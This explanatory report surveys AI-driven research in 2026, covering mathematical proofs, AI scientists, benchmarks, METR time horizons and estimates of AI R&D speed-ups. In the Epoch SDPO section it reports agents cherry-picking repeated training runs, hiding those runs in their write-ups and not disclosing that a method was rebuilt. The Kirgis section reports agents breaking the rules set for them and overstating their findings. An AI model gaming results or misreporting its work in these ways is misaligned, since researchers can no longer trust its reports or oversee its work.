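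The Riemann proof came much sooner than most people expected. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had estimated a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

### How mathematicians responded

Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers already know how well their fluid simulations work, so the answer has little direct use. Mathematicians wanted the new ideas they expected to develop while looking for it.

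On September 11, more than two dozen Fields medalists signed a declaration that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating its problems as benchmarks. OpenAI later announced that an independent group of mathematicians, hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, would advise it on assessing and communicating new results. Gusev and Bernal Neira welcome both steps but doubt that aiming AI at famous problems is itself harmful. They argue that anyone with access to the models can do this, so it will happen whether or not mathematicians approve.

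In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that OpenAI had produced an answer but not yet a solution. They distinguish a logical proof, which establishes that a statement is true and which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which also shows people why it is true, using ideas they can apply elsewhere. Mathematicians used to produce both at once, because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without first grasping the main ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. They consider the opposite failure, an inspiring argument with gaps, at least as serious, since it can delay a field for years.

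The 2026 results give this argument some support. Buckmaster described one of his September papers as "AI slop" and apologized for it. Quanta Magazine quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calling another of Alpöge's papers with Claude, on the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, "so poorly written".

But a proof that is unreadable at first can become clearer later. Tao ranked the three results of November 20 by how well people had understood them. The Euler proof without an outside force was already readable, the Navier–Stokes paper needed more work, and the Riemann proof existed only as code. He expected the Riemann proof to take some time to understand, though Alpöge is available to help explain it.

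### From Adam to the Chalmers laboratory

The longest-running attempt to automate biology is Ross King's series of robot scientists. The first, Adam, tested 20 hypotheses about which yeast genes make certain enzymes. Its experiments supported 12 that had no earlier evidence, and King's team confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments before announcing the work in 2009.

King's second robot, Eve, looked for drugs without having to test every compound in a chemical library. It tested some, learned which chemical features went with a useful effect, and used that to choose what to test next. In 2018 Eve helped to show that triclosan, an ingredient in some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites need.

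In September 2026, King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced a version of Eve that uses language models and automated reasoning. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system that starts with information on yeast's genome and metabolism, along with earlier studies. It identifies questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and uses them to refine what it tests next.

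One of its findings is that glutamate, an amino acid, made spermine, a molecule that cells make, suppress yeast growth by more than their separate effects would predict. The system searches existing knowledge for a possible link between two substances and states it as a hypothesis. Language-model agents turn the hypothesis into an experiment that the laboratory's equipment can carry out. To tell whether the substances interact, the laboratory has to compare yeast grown with neither, with each one alone, and with both. The result goes into a database, where the system can use it to form the next hypothesis.

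The new system can test more kinds of hypothesis than Adam, which could test only one. Its discovery is still modest and concerns a very well-studied organism. King expects people to remain essential for setting research priorities and judging what results mean more broadly.

### Drugs, gene patterns and materials

Most newer systems leave the laboratory work to people. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes how Robin, a system from the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse, searched the literature for a treatment for dry macular degeneration. In this disease, cells that support the retina fail, causing vision loss. Robin proposed looking for drugs that help these cells clear away debris.

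Researchers tested the first drugs Robin suggested on cells in a dish. Robin analyzed the data, suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity and proposed more drugs. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Like Co-Scientist's leukemia drugs, it showed promise in cells but had not been tried in patients with the disease.

FutureHouse's next system, Kosmos, analyzes existing data. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code. In 2025 its developers reported seven findings. Three of them matched results that scientists had already reached but Kosmos had not seen. Independent scientists judged 79% of the statements in its reports accurate, but only 58% of those that interpreted or combined results.

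Anthropic announced on September 23, 2026 that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory, where agents read papers and form hypotheses and human scientists test them. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the company said that a system of 950 agents took 21 hours to make the laboratory's first discovery. The agents searched a library of millions of DNA sequences and found a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described the pattern before, and it compared the pattern to the one that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technique.

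Some biologists were angry at the comparison with CRISPR. In a widely shared post, which the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed, one wrote that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. Biologists still have to work out what such an enzyme does, and then whether they can make it do something useful. Critics also pointed to earlier research on the pattern. Narrowing millions of sequences down to one worth studying is useful, but CRISPR became important because of what scientists learned and built after noticing the repeats.

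In materials science, a self-driving laboratory can run the experiments as well. US government researchers have built such laboratories at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley. Berkeley's A-Lab makes compounds that computer models predict will be stable. Robots mix and heat powders, then X-ray the product. Software compares the X-ray pattern with the target compound's predicted pattern, and if they don't match, an algorithm chooses another recipe. In 2023 the A-Lab team reported making 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

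Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the target was an imaginary, ordered version of a known compound whose atoms are in reality partly mixed at random, a problem that also affected some of GNoME's crystals. The ordered and disordered versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and A-Lab's software had matched the data to the wrong one.

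Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and acknowledged that a person could analyze the X-ray data better. *Nature* later published a correction. The robots could make compounds without help, but the automated analysis was too weak to establish what they had made.

### What one test costs

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

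One of the subagents on the zeta problem used its tools, for example to run a program, 53 times in just over three and a half hours, or about once every four minutes. A typical growth experiment on Adam took four days. Not every use of a tool tests a hypothesis, but an agent can learn from each one before deciding what to do next. At these rates, 90 steps in a row would take the subagent about six hours and Adam almost a year. Adam could start 1,000 experiments a day, but running them in parallel does not shorten a sequence in which each experiment depends on the last.

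The costs of verification differ just as much. Volunteers verified the Riemann proof in a day on computers provided by members of the Lean community, whereas measuring one protein structure costs $100,000 or more. Putting a known proof into a form Lean can check used to be a major expense, but that is changing. In August, Anthropic had Claude agents formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which took eleven days and required people to write only the one-line statement of the goal.

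Finding a proof can be expensive, as the Navier–Stokes search was, but once a proof passes checking, mathematicians don't need to test the theorem again. By contrast, a drug that works on cells in a dish can still fail in animals or people.

### Who made the discovery?

MIT Technology Review observes that AI companies increasingly present their systems as discoverers rather than as instruments like microscopes. Some scientists think this misdescribes research. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, told Undark that "the full-blown shared practice of science" differs from what a computational system does. In his view, discovery involves people interpreting results, arguing about them and deciding what matters, and a predictive model captures only a small part of that.

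The microscope comparison does not fit the zeta result very well. A microscope's user decides where to look and recognizes what is there. Sumner chose the hypothesis but none of the mathematics, and Claude proved a different theorem from the one he asked for. If a discoverer is whoever has the idea, the best candidates are Claude and the mathematicians whose work it combined.

Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof was much larger. He wrote, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge alone, although he credits Claude with one of the crucial ideas.

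De Toffoli and Duede argue for a stricter standard, which requires a proof that people can understand and use. By that standard, neither Alpöge nor Claude has fully solved the Riemann problem until someone extracts the ideas from the code. The biologists who objected to Anthropic's announcement made a similar demand, which would apply equally to a person who reported a pattern without knowing what it did.

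OpenAI says it will not claim the million-dollar prize for the Navier–Stokes problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute said on September 11 that the problem "has apparently been settled". It still has to evaluate the work and decide who gets the credit, and it says it will not hurry.

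## How reliable is the research they produce?

AI agents are fairly reliable at research tasks whose results a computer can check, but much less reliable at research that depends on judgment. In two detailed tests in 2026, agents did the engineering for open-ended AI research projects but made little progress on the research questions, and their papers overstated their findings. Experts need a lot of time to check such papers, and agents can now write them faster than people can read them.

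### Tasks with known answers

Success is easiest to measure on tasks that someone has already solved. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model real bugs from open-source software and runs each project's own tests to check the fix. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. That leaves little room for higher scores, because most benchmarks contain a few faulty tasks.

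MLE-bench tests AI agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a dataset. An agent succeeds if its entry would have earned a medal. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, succeeded in 16.9% of the competitions, or 34.1% when given eight tries at each, according to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). By February 2026 Gemini 3 had reached 64.4%, according to *AI R&D Automation*, an online summary of benchmark results.

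The same summary reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5% on CORE-Bench, a replication benchmark, in December 2025. Gusev and Bernal Neira give a figure of 78% for a model from late 2025, so the two sources may be counting differently, but both figures are far above the best score from 2024. CORE-Bench supplies the original code and data, so a high score means that an agent can get published software running and extract the right numbers. That is useful, but it is little evidence that the agent would notice if a published result was wrong.

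PostTrainBench comes closer to original research. It gives an agent a small language model and a fixed amount of time to improve it through post-training. This is the further training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text, for example to make it better at mathematics. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 in about six months. The best agents in *AI R&D Automation*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for models that people had tuned.

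Some benchmarks measure less than their names suggest. Zhang and colleagues describe one in which 92.2% of a Claude model's programs ran without crashing but only 32.4% solved the scientific task. In another, where systems propose hypotheses based on a dataset, one scored 12.1 with the data and 11.5 without it, so nearly all of its score came from clues in the question. These models are old, but a newer one could exploit the same clues.

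### Asking experts

New research can't be checked against known answers, so someone has to judge it, and judgments of untested ideas are unreliable. In a blind study with 104 researchers, experts rated AI-written ideas for language-technology research as more novel than ideas from other experts. Fujimura (2026) notes in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* that the advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out. AI ratings of novelty have a similar problem. In *ResearchStudio-Idea*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which the ideas that a language model considered more novel were less likely to match what scientists later worked on.

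Experts can judge finished work more confidently, and so far they have mostly been dissatisfied with it. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models, including the two newest, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Time horizons

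A benchmark score of 64% is hard to relate to real work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) therefore proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results, and the task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A model with a horizon of 12 hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours, however long the model takes.

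A 50% success rate is good enough if a test can pick out the successful attempts, but it is much less useful in a long project without such tests. A project of five tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, will come out right about 3% of the time if nobody catches the failures.

Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a working week in November 2026, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year.

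METR published these newer results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had explained part of the difficulty in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She wrote that the best models were close to completing everything in METR's test set. Few of the tasks were very long, and METR had often guessed how long the very long ones would take a person instead of timing someone. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

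For the November update, METR added much longer tasks, again with estimated times, and more open-ended ones. Some of these have no automatic score, so people grade them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that the training methods behind recent gains in coding and mathematics are harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

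The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could actually be 17 hours or 92 hours.

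Equal steps on the chart also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Horizons also seem far longer on benchmark tasks than in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated the estimates from models' scores on other benchmarks, which adds uncertainty, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

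### Can a model invent a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which Epoch AI published in October 2026, tested whether models could make a discovery that people had made but the models had never seen. Owen and Bye chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and no internet access. It had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

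Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from methods that were not new to Sol. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents wrote up their work as a success. When they failed to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and kept those that scored well. If a method has no effect and its runs score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten runs will typically score about 51.5, which looks like a small improvement. The agents' transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of the model). It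 mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own repeats out.

Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which its write-up did not disclose. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original, which suggests that the agents have trouble both finding good ideas and carrying them out.

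Epoch compared the agents with a method that had already succeeded. Most ideas that human researchers try don't work, so a person with the same resources might also have fallen short. The misleading write-ups are harder to excuse, because a researcher can use an honest report of failure but has to check every claim in a report that hides a failure. Owen and Bye also say that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

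### Two questions and two rejections

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public, and gave each paper's research question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for GPUs and full access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

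The authors had spent months on the same question, so they could judge the answer better than an ordinary reviewer could. The agent could not look the answer up. One question was about personas and the other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
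| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers found that the agents had chosen data and experiments without good reason and drawn conclusions that the evidence did not support. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, and the model failed in nearly all the same ways.

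The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. But a mild bias can't explain scores that low. Agents have done much better on tasks with a fixed score. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, starting from 3,290. Kirgis and colleagues list this among the cases where agents beat human experts.

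### How the work goes wrong

The agents in both tests failed in the same few ways, one of which was drifting from the plan. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents rules about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be. The agents broke all of these rules, and neither paper met the conference's formal requirements. The agents also drifted in the research itself, proposing directions much like those of the original authors but rejecting them after trying them only on small, handpicked or artificial datasets.

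Agents also declare their work finished too early. Both of these agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. They stopped with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent, although their papers did not meet their own standard. They also presented negative results as real findings when their experiments were too small to support that conclusion.

AI systems often check earlier research poorly. Kirgis and colleagues' agents engaged only shallowly with other papers. In Epoch's test, the write-ups barely mentioned existing methods even when the agents' reasoning showed they had built on those methods. A reader who trusted these write-ups would think the agents' methods were new.

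Language models sometimes invent citations as well. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 papers that NeurIPS had accepted the year before. People submitted those papers, presumably after using AI to help write them. Software can catch an invented reference by searching for it in a database. Checking whether a real paper supports the claim it is cited for is harder, because someone has to read the paper. Zhang and colleagues describe a specialized test of citation accuracy that skips this step and judges citations from titles and abstracts alone.

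### Can AI reviewers catch the mistakes?

AI reviewers can already catch many of these problems. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to get reviews from another agent and from outside AI tools. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. But the reviews did not help much because the agents were bad at acting on them, usually adding caveats to the text and continuing in the same direction.

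Reviewers can judge research better when they can see how it was done. A paper that reports the best of ten runs can look just like one that reports a typical run, but the logs will show the other nine. Fujimura cites a study that found this kind of selection, and other errors such as misused metrics, far easier to detect from the logs and code than from the paper alone.

Fujimura's own system uses this approach. A coding agent chooses a question about a social problem, does the research on a laptop and writes a paper. A reviewing agent built on another company's model then reruns the study from its records. In five runs, the reviewing agent found interpretation problems in the first drafts, which the coding agent then fixed. Other AI reviewers, who saw only the finished papers, rated all five at or near workshop standard. That rating is hard to interpret without human reviews of the same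 papers, since the Automated Reviewer, for example, accepted about half of the papers that a conference had rejected.

AI reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had three models score 75 AI-written papers. Claude and Gemini ranked the papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.91, but GPT-5.4's correlation with either was only about 0.32. Ravideshik and Kejriwal take the close match between Claude and Gemini as evidence that automated review is reliable, but it could equally mean that both models give higher scores to the same style of writing. Only a comparison with expert judgments or known errors could show which explanation is right.

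Zhang and colleagues argue that a model may agree with experts about how well a paper is organized but still be bad at judging its citations, so each ability needs its own test.

### More results than anyone can read

Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents, which started with only a scope, papers and tools, seem to have done much better than those in either test. They worked on optimization, thermodynamics, transport, catalysis and how particles clump together, and checked what they could with proofs or calculations. They also proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth area, but nobody has carried them out.

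Some of these results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did badly for Epoch and for Kirgis and colleagues. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Unlike the other agents, which were given a question, Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents could pick questions they were able to answer. They also worked mainly on theory, where a proof or a calculation can expose a mistake quickly. And the standard was lower, since Gusev and Bernal Neira describe much of the output as the small advances that make up most of a scientist's work, not as papers for a leading conference.

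The researchers have found no major error so far, but months' worth of the work remains unread and may not be as sound. They do not claim that all of it is correct or new, and in September 2026 they released everything unedited so that others could examine it.

When agents write drafts faster than researchers can check them, the backlog grows for as long as the agents run. If agents write one draft a day and a researcher needs two days to check each one, about 15 drafts will be waiting after a month and 180 after a year. Agents can review one another's work, and a proof assistant can check formal proofs, but somebody still has to decide which results are worth building on.

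### What happens to peer review

Journals and conferences rely on peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before publication. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that this system assumes the author has already checked the work and will answer for it. When a person submits more than they can read, "the first look is already missing", and reviewers cannot make up for that. Reviewers usually have a few hours per paper, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to verify every line.

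Even before agents could write papers, submissions to AI conferences had grown so fast that organizers had trouble finding reviewers who knew each subject. The conferences' decisions also depend heavily on chance. Experiments at NeurIPS, in which two committees reviewed the same papers, showed that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Because peer review is noisy, people who submit many papers have a better chance of getting one accepted, and papers have become very cheap to produce. In Ravideshik and Kejriwal's comparison, the 2025 version of The AI Scientist took 88 minutes and cost $26 per paper, while another system took 20 minutes and cost $9. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of having at least one accepted. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can announce the acceptance without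 mentioning the failures, so one accepted paper is weak evidence of how good a system usually is.

One remedy is for researchers to report how many attempts a system made and what resources it used, as Zhang and colleagues want. Fujimura reported every run of the final system and released records that let others recompute the results. Requiring such disclosures would make it harder to hide failed attempts, but it would give human reviewers more to check unless AI reviewers did part of the work.

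Gusev and Bernal Neira think institutions should decide now what they will do if, for example, AI review becomes as reliable as expert review. Models improve within months, but institutions take years to change, so a review policy designed for today's models will probably take effect after newer ones have replaced them.

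## How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, and AI is probably the main reason. This estimate comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining the company's internal data. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. AI companies also publish counts of the code and working hours that their agents contribute. Those counts have grown much faster, but progress does not increase in proportion to the amount of code written.

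### What the work consists of

Economists who study automation often use O*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. Its tasks for computer scientists are too vague to show how much of AI research a machine can do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore lists more than sixty tasks that people do at a leading AI company and sorts them into six phases. If the company wants its model to get better at mathematics, the phases might look like this:

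- **Decide:** Managers choose whether to pursue the goal and how much compute to spend on it.
- **Design:** Researchers come up with a new way to train the model.
- **Build:** Engineers write the training code and collect mathematics problems.
- **Run:** They start the training, watch for trouble and restart it when a machine fails.
- **Analyze:** Researchers work out whether the model improved, and why.
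- **Communicate:** They report the results to the people who decide what to do next.

Epoch AI also rates how far AI has automated each task, from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI's first ratings were its researchers' judgments, but the scale gave companies a common way to describe their work.

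OpenAI used the six phases to classify the text that its researchers' coding agents produce. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in January the agents mostly wrote code for experiments and infrastructure, which belongs to the build phase. By August their output had grown in every phase, notably in monitoring training runs and giving technical help. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the text. Measuring text may understate the agents' part in planning, because a decision takes fewer words than a program. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

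### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the goal. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher, still working under human supervision, by March 2028.

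The definition covers only well-defined tasks, and an intern can be very useful on those without being able to choose a good research question. The definition is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol could not invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

OpenAI's agents now run for more hours than its researchers work. In mid-August, agents in the research organization ran for a total of about 25 hours for every eight-hour day a person worked, often several at once. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

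Running time is a poor measure of work done. An agent may finish in ten minutes what would take a person a day, or spend a day on something useless. OpenAI therefore also measured how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It had an AI system judge the outcomes and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed someone to intervene at least once. The analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which may be the ones where agents are least reliable.

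Researchers at OpenAI are also running more experiments. In August, the number per experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, even though the company had paused some training that summer after a security incident. But OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, and more compute lets researchers run more experiments whether or not they use agents.

The evidence is clearer that agents have removed one bottleneck. OpenAI's researchers now post less often in an internal channel they used for help with infrastructure problems. Attendance fell at several teams' regular help sessions, and one team stopped holding them. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people.

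### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index, based on Epoch AI's automation scale, to measure how much of the company's research AI does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese summary, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked at level 3 or higher on more than 90% of the work, but none of it reached level 5.

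To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned each kind its level.

This method covers far more of the work than counting code does, but the model is grading its own contribution. If it overrates its work, the 26% is too high. The rise since February is better evidence, as long as Claude applied the same standard in both months. Even so, a category can move from level 3 to level 4 without the research going much faster, for example if a person spends the saved time checking the result.

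Anthropic's figures on code have risen even more sharply. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026, active contributors merged an average of eight times as much finished code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2021–2024. The multiple was 2.5 in late 2025 and 5.8 in early 2026. Anthropic counts anyone who wrote code in the previous twelve months as an active contributor.

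In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae (2026). Each engineer's daily contribution in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The earlier figure uses a different baseline, so comparing the two does not show how much output grew between the second and third quarters.

### From more code to more research

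Kwa used the eightfold figure in July 2026 to estimate the researcher speed-up, the factor by which AI multiplies the useful output of a researcher's time. His simplest formula, the Cobb–Douglas one, is

U = Mᵇ

where U is the researcher speed-up, M is the growth in code output, and b is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and b = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI helps with nothing except code. If it also made everything else 1.3 times faster, the speed-up would be about 3.2.

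The answer could also depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, but it barely does when code output has grown about eightfold. In Kwa's more general formula, g is how much faster people code per hour:

U = [b × g^(σ−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ−1))

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but M = 8 limits its possible values, because the amount of code depends on how fast people write it and how much time they spend writing it.

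| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speed per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 |

The researcher speed-up comes out close to 2.8 whether extra code is a good or a poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers soon have enough code and spend less time coding. They can then produce eight times as much only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees many hours for other work. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, so a smaller gain in coding speed is enough to explain the eightfold output. The top row is implausible because it implies that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding.

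This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful because language models often write more lines than a person would for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, adjusting for it reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold, and the simple formula then gives a speed-up of 2.1.

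Some of the extra code is also barely useful, like the dashboard in METR's example. Suppose a researcher who used to write 100 lines a day now writes 800, but 500 of them are worth a tenth as much as the old ones. The 800 lines are then worth as much as 350 of the old ones, and the speed-up is the square root of 3.5, or about 1.9.

This formula gives a speed-up below 2 only if padding and low-value code together cancel more than half of the extra output. Kwa thinks this is possible but unlikely. Most of Anthropic's code was probably already AI-written when output was 2.5 times the old level, so padding can't explain much of the later growth. He estimates a speed-up of about 2.5.

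Researchers may also spend their time badly. The formula assumes they divide it between coding and other work in whatever way helps the research most, but coding with an agent can be more fun than thinking about a confusing result. A commenter on Kwa's post described a related problem in product development, where people can now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

The calculation is much less certain with the 45-fold figure, because the result then depends heavily on the elasticity. The simple formula gives a speed-up of 6.7, but the general formula with an elasticity of 0.5 gives only 3.7. The elasticity hardly matters when output has grown about eightfold.

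### Researchers and research speed up by different amounts

Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers would not measure the speed-up of AI research as a whole, because research also needs compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, suggests calculating the overall speed-up by multiplying the researcher speed-up raised to the power 0.55 by the growth in compute raised to the power 0.45. By this formula, if compute stays the same, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research about 1.8 times as fast, and they would need to be 3.5 times as productive to double its pace.

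This helps to explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling. It added that the gains were "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Kwa's estimate is for researchers alone, so both estimates could be right.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from METR's later finding that the overall rate of progress has doubled. Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same compute. AI has not made compute grow faster, so progress from better methods must have more than doubled. For example, if compute and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two to four means better methods now have to contribute three.

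Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute has not grown faster, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much work. Cotra puts the multiple at four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the speed-up needed today may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold. This is close to Cotra's figure but is weak evidence for it, because METR's 2025 trial showed that self-reports are unreliable. In an earlier survey in March, the median Anthropic respondent reported four times the usual output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests asking employees more detailed questions and allowing for low-value tasks that they would not have done without AI.

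### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR instead measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to information that outside researchers normally never see. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the work. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

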